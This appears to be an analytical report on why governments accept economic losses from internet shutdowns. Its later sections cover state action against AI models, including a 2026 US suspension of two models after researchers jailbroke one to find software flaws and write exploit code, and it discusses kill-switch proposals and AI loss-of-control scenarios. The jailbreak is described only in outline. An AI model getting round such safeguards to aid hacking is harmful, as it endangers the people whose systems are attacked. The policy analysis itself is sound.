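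The definition went far beyond shutdowns, which makes the share for democracies less surprising. It included the arrest of two people who had tweeted police locations during a 2009 summit in Pittsburgh. Officials most often cited cultural and religious morals, and their most common political reason was national security.

Howard and colleagues argued that authoritarian governments could not keep the internet off for long, because of economic damage and pressure from abroad. They also noted that a shutdown hampers the state's own response to a crisis, so a government that orders one must be willing to disable part of its own security apparatus. The usual formulas for estimating losses leave out this effect.

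Tigray's two years offline and Iran's 87-day shutdown have since disproved the claim about duration, but the argument helps explain how those governments kept the shutdowns going for so long. Ethiopia cut off a region with little online business, and Iran had built a domestic network that kept its banks and ministries running.

The dilemma is also weaker than it first seemed because shutdowns are temporary. A government can let the economy grow with the internet for years and cut access only when it feels in danger. Uganda has combined full shutdowns during elections with blocks on major platforms before and after them. Maria Xynou of OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, thinks this suggests an attempt to get the most political effect at the least cost, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026).

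In 2025, hours of full blackout rose by 47% and hours of single-platform blocks rose by 66%, according to the mobile operator Vodafone. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, had forecast that full blackouts would become less common as governments learned to block particular sites and services instead.

### Elections and telecom ownership in Africa

*Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) examines why some African governments shut down the internet during elections and others don't. It covers 33 elections held in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Ten had a shutdown, counting throttling and platform blocks.

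For each election, they recorded whether the country was an autocracy, whether the state owned a majority of at least one internet provider, and whether anyone other than the government had committed election violence. They then looked for combinations of these conditions that always occurred with a shutdown or never did.

| Combination | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with a state-owned provider | 6 | 6 |
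| Election violence, no state-owned provider | 4 | 4 |
| Democracy with a state-owned provider | 14 | 0 |
| No election violence, no state-owned provider | 9 | 0 |

Autocrats with a state-owned provider shut down the internet whether or not there was violence, while those without one did so only alongside violence. This suggests that autocrats need less provocation when the order is easy to carry out.

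The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it appears because the sample is small and two of the six cases in the top row, Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, were hard to classify. Both governments disrupted the internet so often that it was unclear whether the disruptions were related to the elections. The research also does not measure economic loss, so it helps explain which governments order shutdowns but not how large a loss they would accept.

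Private ownership did not protect users in the Republic of Congo, where all three providers were private and all shut down service in 2016. Freyburg and Garbe suspect that companies are more willing to comply if they come from emerging economies and want to expand in Africa, or if their owners are close to the ruling family. In Uganda that year, the main operators obeyed, but Vodafone Uganda, which mostly belonged to British and Dutch companies, stayed connected. That is only one company, but Telenor's departure from Myanmar also suggests that some foreign owners find such orders harder to accept.

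### Blackouts and killings in Syria

Syria's government cut off the whole country's internet several times during the civil war, which was easy because most access depended on a state-owned provider. In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) compared these blackouts with daily records of people killed by government forces. The data covered March 2011 to September 2013, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

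Government forces killed significantly more people during blackouts, especially in areas where they were fighting armed opponents. Gohdes argues that the army cut the network to make it harder for rebels to coordinate. In Good Authority, a political science publication, Gohdes adds that rebels used their phones' location services to find targets and aim weapons.

Gohdes tested an alternative explanation, that the government cut the internet to hide massacres. She estimated how many killings had gone undocumented and found no systematic difference between days with and without the internet. Either the government was not trying to hide killings or it failed to.

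The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* notes that fighting had already increased significantly on the day before a blackout. This is consistent with an army preparing an offensive, but it also means the blackout cannot have caused all of the extra killing. There were only seven national blackouts between 2011 and 2014, so a few large battles could have strongly influenced the result. Gohdes also measured killings rather than territory, so the result does not show whether the blackouts helped the army win.

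Good Authority's *In dozens of countries, governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* describes later data covering separate regions and more than 65,000 lethal attacks on civilians between 2013 and 2015. The government's killings tended to be targeted where it left the internet on, and were more indiscriminate where it restricted access. Internet access lets security agencies read messages and identify particular opponents, so a government that cuts it off gives up intelligence as well as economic output.

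Concealment seems to have mattered more outside Syria. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes concludes that Iran's 2019 shutdown was partly an attempt to cover up violence by the security forces. Gohdes also reports that national shutdowns worldwide tend to coincide with more state repression. Activists in Syria could organise the documentation of deaths over years of war, whereas Iran's crackdown was over within days.

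### Why a ruler might prefer a poorer country

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers may hold back economic growth, even though they could tax it, because it can make them lose power. In their model, a ruler can adopt a new technology that raises national output at no cost. A ruler certain to stay in office would always adopt it. But the technology may also enrich rivals or weaken the ruler's control, which makes the ruler easier to replace. If that danger outweighs the extra revenue, the ruler blocks the technology. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

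In the nineteenth century, Austria-Hungary's rulers distrusted railways because they thought trains would help revolution spread, and Russia's tsars resisted industry until they lost the Crimean War. Britain's landowners were secure enough to let industry grow, while American politicians faced too much competition to risk blocking it. Rulers are therefore most likely to hold back growth when they are firmly in power but can see how they might lose it.

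The people who gain from a technology could in principle pay the ruler to allow it, but Acemoglu and Robinson point out that this fails when the ruler's own position is at stake, because nobody can guarantee the payments after the ruler has fallen. Similarly, even if Iranian firms had offered the government every dollar they were losing in January 2026, they could not have promised that it would survive the protests.

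This theory fits Iran, Uganda and Myanmar fairly well. It fits India less well, because Indian parties compete hard for power and shutdowns there are common. But most of India's long shutdowns were in places with too few voters to threaten the national government.

Acemoglu and Robinson also expect foreign threats to make rulers more willing to modernise, since a backward country is easy to invade. Russia and Iran restricted their networks during wars, which seems to contradict this. Duration may explain the difference, since a month without mobile data does not leave an army technologically behind the way decades without railways did.

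In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith start from the size of the "winning coalition", the people a leader must reward to stay in office. An elected president needs the support of millions and can only reward them with things that benefit everybody, such as roads and safety. A military ruler may need only some officers and businessmen, whom he can reward individually with contracts and luxuries.

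Leaders also have to prevent revolutions. They can improve life for everyone, or restrict what the theory calls coordination goods, such as a free press, the right to assemble and easy communication. Restricting these makes it harder for opponents to organise, but also makes workers and firms less productive. Leaders who depend on taxing them therefore lose much more revenue than leaders who live off oil, minerals or foreign aid.

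The theory also suggests why governments sell or hand out exemptions. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, a leader who restricts communication must compensate the coalition, because its members lose communication too. Iran's "white" SIM cards, which exempt well-connected people from the restrictions, are a direct form of this compensation.

Russia and Iran export oil, an industry that does not rely on social media to reach customers. The Taliban rely heavily on customs duties, which their national shutdown interrupted, and they restored access in two days. These cases fit the theory, but they are few, and each has other explanations. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested whether leaders with oil or aid stay in power longer, but not whether they order more shutdowns.

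### The decision as an inequality

Both theories imply that a government may gain from a shutdown that makes the country poorer. The condition is:

**fall in the risk of losing power × value of staying in power > ruling group's share × national loss**

Suppose a shutdown would cost a country $1.2 billion, and the ruling group would bear a tenth of that, or $120 million. If the group values staying in power at $20 billion, its share of the loss is 0.6% of that value. The shutdown is then worth it to the group if it lowers the risk of losing power by more than 0.6 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%. If the group bore the whole loss, the risk would have to fall by more than 6 points.

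| Change to the example | Ruling group's loss | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | 0.6 points |
| Ruling group bears the whole loss | $1.2 billion | 6 points |
| A whitelist halves its share | $60 million | 0.3 points |
| The national loss doubles | $240 million | 1.2 points |
| Staying in power is worth $5 billion | $120 million | 2.4 points |

Iran's estimated losses of $35–80 million a day add up to $3–7 billion over an 87-day shutdown. If the ruling group again bears a tenth of the losses and has $20 billion at stake, a reduction in risk of 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points would offset its share. If some of its members also make money from the shutdown, for instance because it removes competitors from the market, the group's net loss could be zero or negative, and almost any reduction in risk would be enough.

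The government also faces the decision again every day. If the $1.2 billion loss is spread evenly over 30 days, each day costs the ruling group $4 million, so another day offline is worthwhile to the group only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.02 points. It easily might during a mass protest, but it may not once the streets are quiet. This is one reason a shutdown can end even when its daily cost hasn't changed.

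The value of staying in power is the hardest term to estimate. It may be modest for a president who can retire safely, while a general who expects prison or execution may value it above any sum of money. Nobody has measured it, and an analyst can justify any decision afterwards by choosing a high enough number. The inequality is therefore better for comparing cases than for predicting them. It implies that shutdowns should last longer where outsiders bear the loss, as in Kashmir and Tigray, and end sooner when the loss reaches officials, as in Afghanistan.

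The formula also needs adjusting for threats unrelated to losing power. Iraq, for example, shuts down the internet to stop pupils cheating in exams. In such cases, the left side should be the harm the government wants to prevent, multiplied by how much the shutdown reduces its probability.

A shutdown may also raise the risk of losing power. Suppose it has a 70% chance of lowering that risk by 2 percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by 3. On average it lowers the risk by half a point, less than the 0.6-point reduction the ruling group needs. The chance that a shutdown backfires could therefore determine whether it is worth ordering.

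### Do shutdowns reduce unrest?

Egypt in 2011 is the best-known case of a shutdown that may have backfired. Howard and colleagues write that the authorities did not expect the blackout to bring more protesters into the streets. In a 2014 study of the same days, Navid Hassanpour gives three reasons why it might have. It angered or worried people who had ignored the protests, made them go outside to find out what was happening, and scattered the protests across Cairo instead of concentrating them in Tahrir Square, which made them harder for the police to control.

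The protests spread on January 28, but that was the first Friday after they began. Organisers had called for large demonstrations after midday prayers, and the Muslim Brotherhood, then Egypt's largest opposition group, had told its members to join. Turnout would probably have risen sharply that day even with the internet on. Hassanpour's explanation is plausible, but one Friday in one city is not enough evidence to tell how much the blackout added to the protests.

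Jan Rydzak's 2019 study used many more cases, comparing shutdowns and protests in India day by day during 2016. Violent protest increased more over successive days under a blackout than when people stayed connected. The effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak suggests that people who cannot coordinate may turn to violence because a riot, unlike a peaceful march, needs no planning. A 2020 study of African countries by Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo also found that shutdowns did not reliably stop protests.

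All of these results have the same weakness. Governments order shutdowns when unrest is rising or they expect it to rise, so more unrest during a shutdown does not show that the shutdown caused it. Suppose a city has 10 protests on the day officials cut the internet and 25 the next day, but would have had 40 that day without the cut. Someone who compares the two days may conclude that the shutdown backfired, although it prevented 15 protests.

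The error can also go the other way, making shutdowns look more effective than they are. If officials act at the peak of the unrest, protests will probably fall soon afterwards whether or not the internet is cut. Police often impose curfews and make arrests at the same time, and these may be what reduces the protests. Researchers may also miss protests during a blackout, because most of their data come from news reports. Since missed protests would make a shutdown look more successful, this last problem strengthens Rydzak's finding a little.

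Rydzak's daily comparison reduces these problems but does not remove them, because officials may cut off the districts where they already expect the worst violence. A better test would need shutdowns that start for reasons unrelated to unrest. Exam shutdowns come closest, but they last a few hours and usually happen when nobody is protesting. Researchers have used breaks in undersea cables to study economic growth, and could also use them to study what happens to protests when a country loses its connection by accident.

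Some evidence is in governments' favour. Adhya found that faster mobile internet worsened the economic damage from riots in India, which suggests that slowing connections could limit it. Garbe (2023) used survey data, election monitors' reports and interviews to study Uganda's 2016 election, when the government blocked social media. Violence was higher in opposition strongholds where more people had been online before the disruption, and it was aimed at voters. Politicians, journalists and activists said the disruption had made it harder to challenge electoral malpractice.

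This suggests a benefit that protest counts would miss. A government that has rigged an election may not mind a few more protests if the opposition cannot collect evidence of fraud in time. Garbe's result also has a timing problem, because the authorities may have planned violence in those districts anyway.

Rulers presumably care most about staying in power, and their record of doing so after shutdowns is mixed. Mubarak resigned two weeks after Egypt's blackout began. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country in August 2024, less than three weeks after her government imposed a national blackout. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, which helped set off protests that brought the government down within a week. The governments of Iran, Myanmar, Uganda and the Republic of Congo survived their shutdowns. Simply counting these outcomes would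 not show whether shutdowns work, because governments order the most drastic ones when they are already in danger of falling.

In its September 2026 report *Network Shutdowns in a Connected World*, Vodafone found little evidence that shutdowns achieve their aims and judged the security case for them to be often overstated. Shutdowns can block emergency calls, interfere with the monitoring of cyberattacks and leave people with only rumours for information.

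Vodafone has a commercial reason to want fewer shutdowns because they interrupt the service it sells, and its staff have to carry out the orders. *Network shutdowns*, a company policy page, says Vodafone's lawyers interpret these orders as narrowly as the law allows. The company still accepts that a narrow, time-limited restriction may be justified in exceptional circumstances. Its report includes contributions from independent experts, but the report's figure for the worldwide cost in 2025 seems to be Top10VPN's total.

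A lack of evidence that shutdowns work does not show that they fail. Governments hold police and intelligence records that might settle the question, but they have rarely published a serious evaluation. Research so far gives good reason to doubt that shutdowns reliably stop protests. There is much less evidence on whether they help a ruler stay in power, or whether a short local shutdown can slow a riot in its first hours.

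### Habit, poor information and security agencies

Governments may order many shutdowns without weighing the benefit against the loss, although the inequality assumes that they do. Schneier (2025), in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, calls shutdowns a "knee-jerk response" to unrest in many countries, and York writes that authorities increasingly treat them as a standard measure in politically sensitive periods. Senegal had five politically motivated shutdowns in three years, according to Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026).

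The Republic of Congo cut off the internet for two days around its March 2026 election, ten years after doing the same. The Internet Society's *Are Congo and Uganda Election-related Internet Shutdowns a Sign of Things to Come?* (2026) warns of more shutdowns in countries with upcoming elections that have shut down the internet before.

A government that repeatedly shuts down the internet is not necessarily acting out of habit. A ruler who faces the same opponents at every election, with the same control over the operators, may reach the same decision each time. Habit is a better explanation when officials ignore changes in the cost or the threat. Some officials clearly do consider the cost, as when Uganda exempted banks and tax platforms in 2026 and Iraq scheduled its exam shutdowns for the early morning. The evidence for habit is stronger in India, where states have cut access over exam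 cheating and minor local crime. The officials in Assam who cited outdated rules had probably copied an old order.

Officials order some shutdowns out of habit, which affects how the whole record should be interpreted. A state official who routinely orders a shutdown before every exam has not shown any willingness to accept large losses, and might hesitate to give an unfamiliar order in response to a new kind of threat.

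Poor information about costs is another possible explanation. Published estimates differ so much that officials could honestly believe the loss was small.

Authoritarian governments have a further problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe also called the dictator's dilemma. He argued that repression makes rulers less secure because it deprives them of information about discontent (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*). A shutdown probably makes this worse, since officials lose the online complaints and news from which they might have learned how badly the shutdown was going. The Taliban may not have known how much their own ministries depended on the internet until it stopped.

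Governments that impose the longest shutdowns keep them going knowingly, because the losses become obvious, as they did in Iran. Rulers also knowingly restrict information in other areas. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on authoritarian governments, describes limits on the media as a strategic choice that makes the bureaucracy less efficient but helps the government survive.

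A better rival explanation is that the people who order shutdowns are not responsible for the economy. A security committee recommended Uganda's shutdown in 2026, and home secretaries order India's. A police chief who leaves the internet on before a deadly riot may lose their job, but nobody will hold them responsible for a shop's lost sales. Economic losses count for almost nothing to such an official, so even a small or doubtful reduction in risk seems worthwhile. The government might have decided differently if the finance ministry had also had to agree.

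Unlike a ruler weighing costs against benefits, security officials have no reason to commission studies of what a shutdown costs, and India's home ministry has not commissioned any. They also have little reason to check whether a shutdown worked, because they can take the credit if violence falls and, if it rises, argue that it would have been worse without the shutdown.

It also fits how the national shutdowns in Afghanistan and Iran ended, once officials who had to answer for the damage gained more influence over the decision. In Iran, the end of the fighting probably helped too.

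## Government action against AI systems judged dangerous

Officials who order internet shutdowns are rarely held accountable for the economic damage. In June 2026 American officials forced an AI company to withdraw its two most advanced models. No AI had escaped human control, but the officials feared that people would use the models for cyberattacks. Most users around the world, including American firms, lost access to them for nearly three weeks.

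### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have a very capable hacking tool.

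Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

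The department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model on national security grounds. The order did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

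Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too. An official had told Axios that the administration first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. The second statement supports Transformer's interpretation, because a model that every American could use would hardly be locked down. If Transformer is right, the officials knowingly accepted some loss to American firms.

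### How the controls ended

According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. As in Russia and Iran, approved organisations regained access before the public did. The American exemption also served the order's purpose, because these organisations could use Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did.

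Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption continued after the models came back. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

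It is unclear how much danger the order removed. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If these findings are right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though it says that government researchers also found its safeguards extremely strong.

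The government's case was stronger than Amazon's examples alone suggest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and someone might have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic had said that perfect protection was probably impossible and that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of tasks. Officials had to decide before they knew whether this technique would lead to one. Governments make a similar argument when they cut off the internet at the first sign of a riot.

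### Safety or political pressure

The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or dislike of the company had motivated the order. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government also took no action against several models that could do everything described in Amazon's report.

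The government's treatment of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is evidence that it was worried about more than one company. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Department of Defense for work on classified systems, but at the government's request it released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners on June 26. OpenAI said it did not think this should become the long-term practice, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

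OpenAI therefore faced a delay of about 12 days for new models, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using. Hostility toward Anthropic could explain the harsher treatment, but so could the company's refusal to pause its release when officials first asked. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it argues that President Trump's record of retaliating against opponents and the secrecy of the process leave little reason to trust the administration's motives. Officials may have been both worried about hacking and glad to put pressure on Anthropic, and the public evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

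Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly ruled out a mandatory licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October the think tank's Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

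Conner's description of the system as licensing in practice is persuasive, because after June 12 any company that received a "voluntary" request had seen what could happen if it refused. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it had not hired the experts it needed, and he called its approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" (Politico, quoted in PYMNTS). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

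### What the suspension cost

The available evidence on losses is mostly descriptive. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but few businesses could have come to depend on the model in three days, and nearly all of them could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's model. They lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model. In this respect the suspension was more like a block on one messaging app while similar apps still work than like an internet blackout.

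Companies whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model had more trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that they could face interruptions, and they had to find and redirect every tool that might send requests to Fable 5. The firm also advised companies to check which foreign employees could reach the model, directly or through other software, because the same problem might arise with future models.

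Anthropic presumably lost some sales and had to divert staff to the new filter. Bove saw a larger risk to its plan to sell shares to the public, since investors might hesitate to buy into a company whose products the government could shut down. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by July 1 the company had filed paperwork for the sale with regulators.

The wider losses are forecasts. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that case-by-case interventions without clear rules have caused major uncertainty. Both effects are plausible, but a suspension of under three weeks is too short to show either.

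The Commerce Department's June order, as written, would have cut off only foreigners from the models, although an American company would have lost their business. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users, and some American organisations were the first to get it back. The order resembles the longest shutdowns in India and Ethiopia, whose governments also placed most of the losses on people with little influence over them. But its cost was probably so small that it is weak evidence of how much a government would give up.

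### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

In an earlier case, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy and restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. As in 2026, the authority had not ordered the company to shut off the whole service, but that was the quickest way to comply.

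The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first paper, in 2023, they studied more than 8,000 users and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people looked for ways around the block. In a later version, with more than 36,000 users, they found instead that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

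The later result is more reliable because its sample is larger, but it leaves the total effect unclear. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the suspension of ChatGPT than shares in less exposed firms. That gap is far too large for four weeks without ChatGPT to explain, so either investors feared lasting restrictions or something else was affecting those firms.

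ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy restricted it. Firms have since built AI into programming, customer service and much else, so a four-week suspension of every major model would do far more damage now. Italy's authority was also acting against a threat to privacy, which is much smaller than the threats that have led governments to accept large losses. In January 2025 the authority ordered a similar restriction on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, again over personal data.

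### The proposed British shutdown power

The United States and Italy adapted laws written for other purposes. Some members of the British Parliament wanted the government to have an emergency power to order an AI system or data center switched off. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding this power to a cybersecurity bill. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, eleven MPs from several parties supported the proposal, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

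The text, Sobel (2026), *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have let ministers write regulations creating the power. A minister could then order a shutdown with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
- An AI system running in a data center had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously.
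- The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The first condition would have made a minister wait until a network was already in trouble, whereas Russian officials cut mobile data before drones arrive. The amendment also covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. A model that escaped from a laboratory before its release might not have qualified, although Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

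The amendment would have required data center operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, setting up secure communications with the government and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have reopened until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. The text did not require the minister to estimate the economic loss or weigh it against the danger.

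The amendment would have given operators a right to go to the High Court once the government had stepped in to enforce the rules, for instance by closing a building. The government could have given written notice afterwards. The court could have cancelled the government's requirements or ordered compensation. This right is narrower than the chance to challenge a planned shutdown that Computer Weekly describes. An operator that obeyed the minister's first order would have had to rely on the ordinary courts, and might have had to bear the whole loss without compensation.

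By September 2026 the bill was in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. It was meant to stop a "runaway system" before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. His concern is closer to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend.

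The British government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing a BBC article, reports the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or other countries developed the same systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the decision. In Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), he says that a switch in one country would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI companies and control of the whole infrastructure.

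This objection is strong when the danger comes from a model that runs abroad. British users lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an American order to an American company, and Britain could not have cut off users in the rest of the world the same way. It is weaker when the computers are in Britain. If attackers were using a British data center to disable hospitals, switching off the data center could stop that attack even if copies of the model existed elsewhere.

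Ministers preferred to gather information, and on October 19 the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) seems to describe the same clause as very broad authority to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections cost the economy far less than a shutdown, but it is unclear how Britain would enforce them against a company with no British offices.

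Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, expected a major vote on the bill on November 24. It is unclear whether the Lords voted on the shutdown power that day. Either way, the power was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it and has a large majority in the Commons, which can overturn changes made by the Lords.

### American bills and the request on cryptography

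Members of the US Congress have proposed writing the government's power to act against dangerous AI systems into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three major bills or drafts existed by December 4, 2026, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

US proposals differ in how early the government could act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would go further and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The Center for American Progress mentions another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. It wants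 any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

The Commerce Department removed Fable 5 without any of these laws. A law would mainly change who has to justify the decision, and a company could insist on evidence before withdrawing its product. That might prevent a politically motivated shutdown but could also delay an urgent one.

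In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in methods used to protect data. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

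In their joint statement of December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because discoveries would not stay in one country or a few laboratories. The British government had made a similar argument about dangerous models. The danger was again misuse, and a pause would have interrupted some of the companies' research but not their customers' services.

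## Whether an AI threat would lead a government to accept similar losses

No government has yet acted against AI at a high cost to its own economy. The US directive of June 2026 removed two models for less than three weeks, and the amendments in the British Parliament would only have created a power to do more. Predictions about how a government would treat a more dangerous system therefore rest on exercises and comparisons with other emergencies.

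### Three acts of rising cost

Whether a government would accept similar losses depends heavily on what it would have to switch off. It could order a company to withdraw one model, close the data centers where AI systems run, or cut the country's networks so that a system could not spread. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly sorts responses, from measures affecting a single facility to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump in cost between closing one data center and closing many, because a system that one closure cannot stop is probably running in many places.

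Withdrawing a model is the cheapest of the three because customers can switch to another one, but they could not do so if officials found the same danger in every advanced model.

For the second act, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) gives a sense of scale by using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the AI boom has added to GDP. Spending on data centers has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year. If the boom ended and the gains on AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, with no recession.

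These figures cover construction spending and investors' wealth, but not what firms would lose if the AI services they use stopped working. That loss may still be modest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that it had so far had little effect on national productivity. They did most of their analysis by June 2026. They expect the effect to become large, so a closure would cost more each year a government waited.

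AI companies lease much of their computing capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which also host payroll systems, online shops and hospital records. An order that closed a whole data center could stop those services too, and nobody seems to have estimated the cost.

A long closure would also hurt lenders. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the buildout between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that much of the borrowing takes forms that hide the risk. If a closure bankrupted the borrowers, the damage could be well above Furman's estimate, which assumes the end of the boom would be roughly the reverse of its start.

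Cutting the networks would cost the most. The 12-hour mobile shutdown in Rajasthan in 2021 reduced economic activity there by about 25%. If a nationwide shutdown in the United States reduced output by the same share, one week would cost about 0.5% of annual GDP, as much as the first year of Furman's reversed boom. The loss could easily be higher, since the Rajasthan shutdown fell on a Sunday and left fixed lines working.

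### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The research institute RAND has used role-play to study how American officials might respond to an AI system outside human control. Its report *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The players took the roles of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

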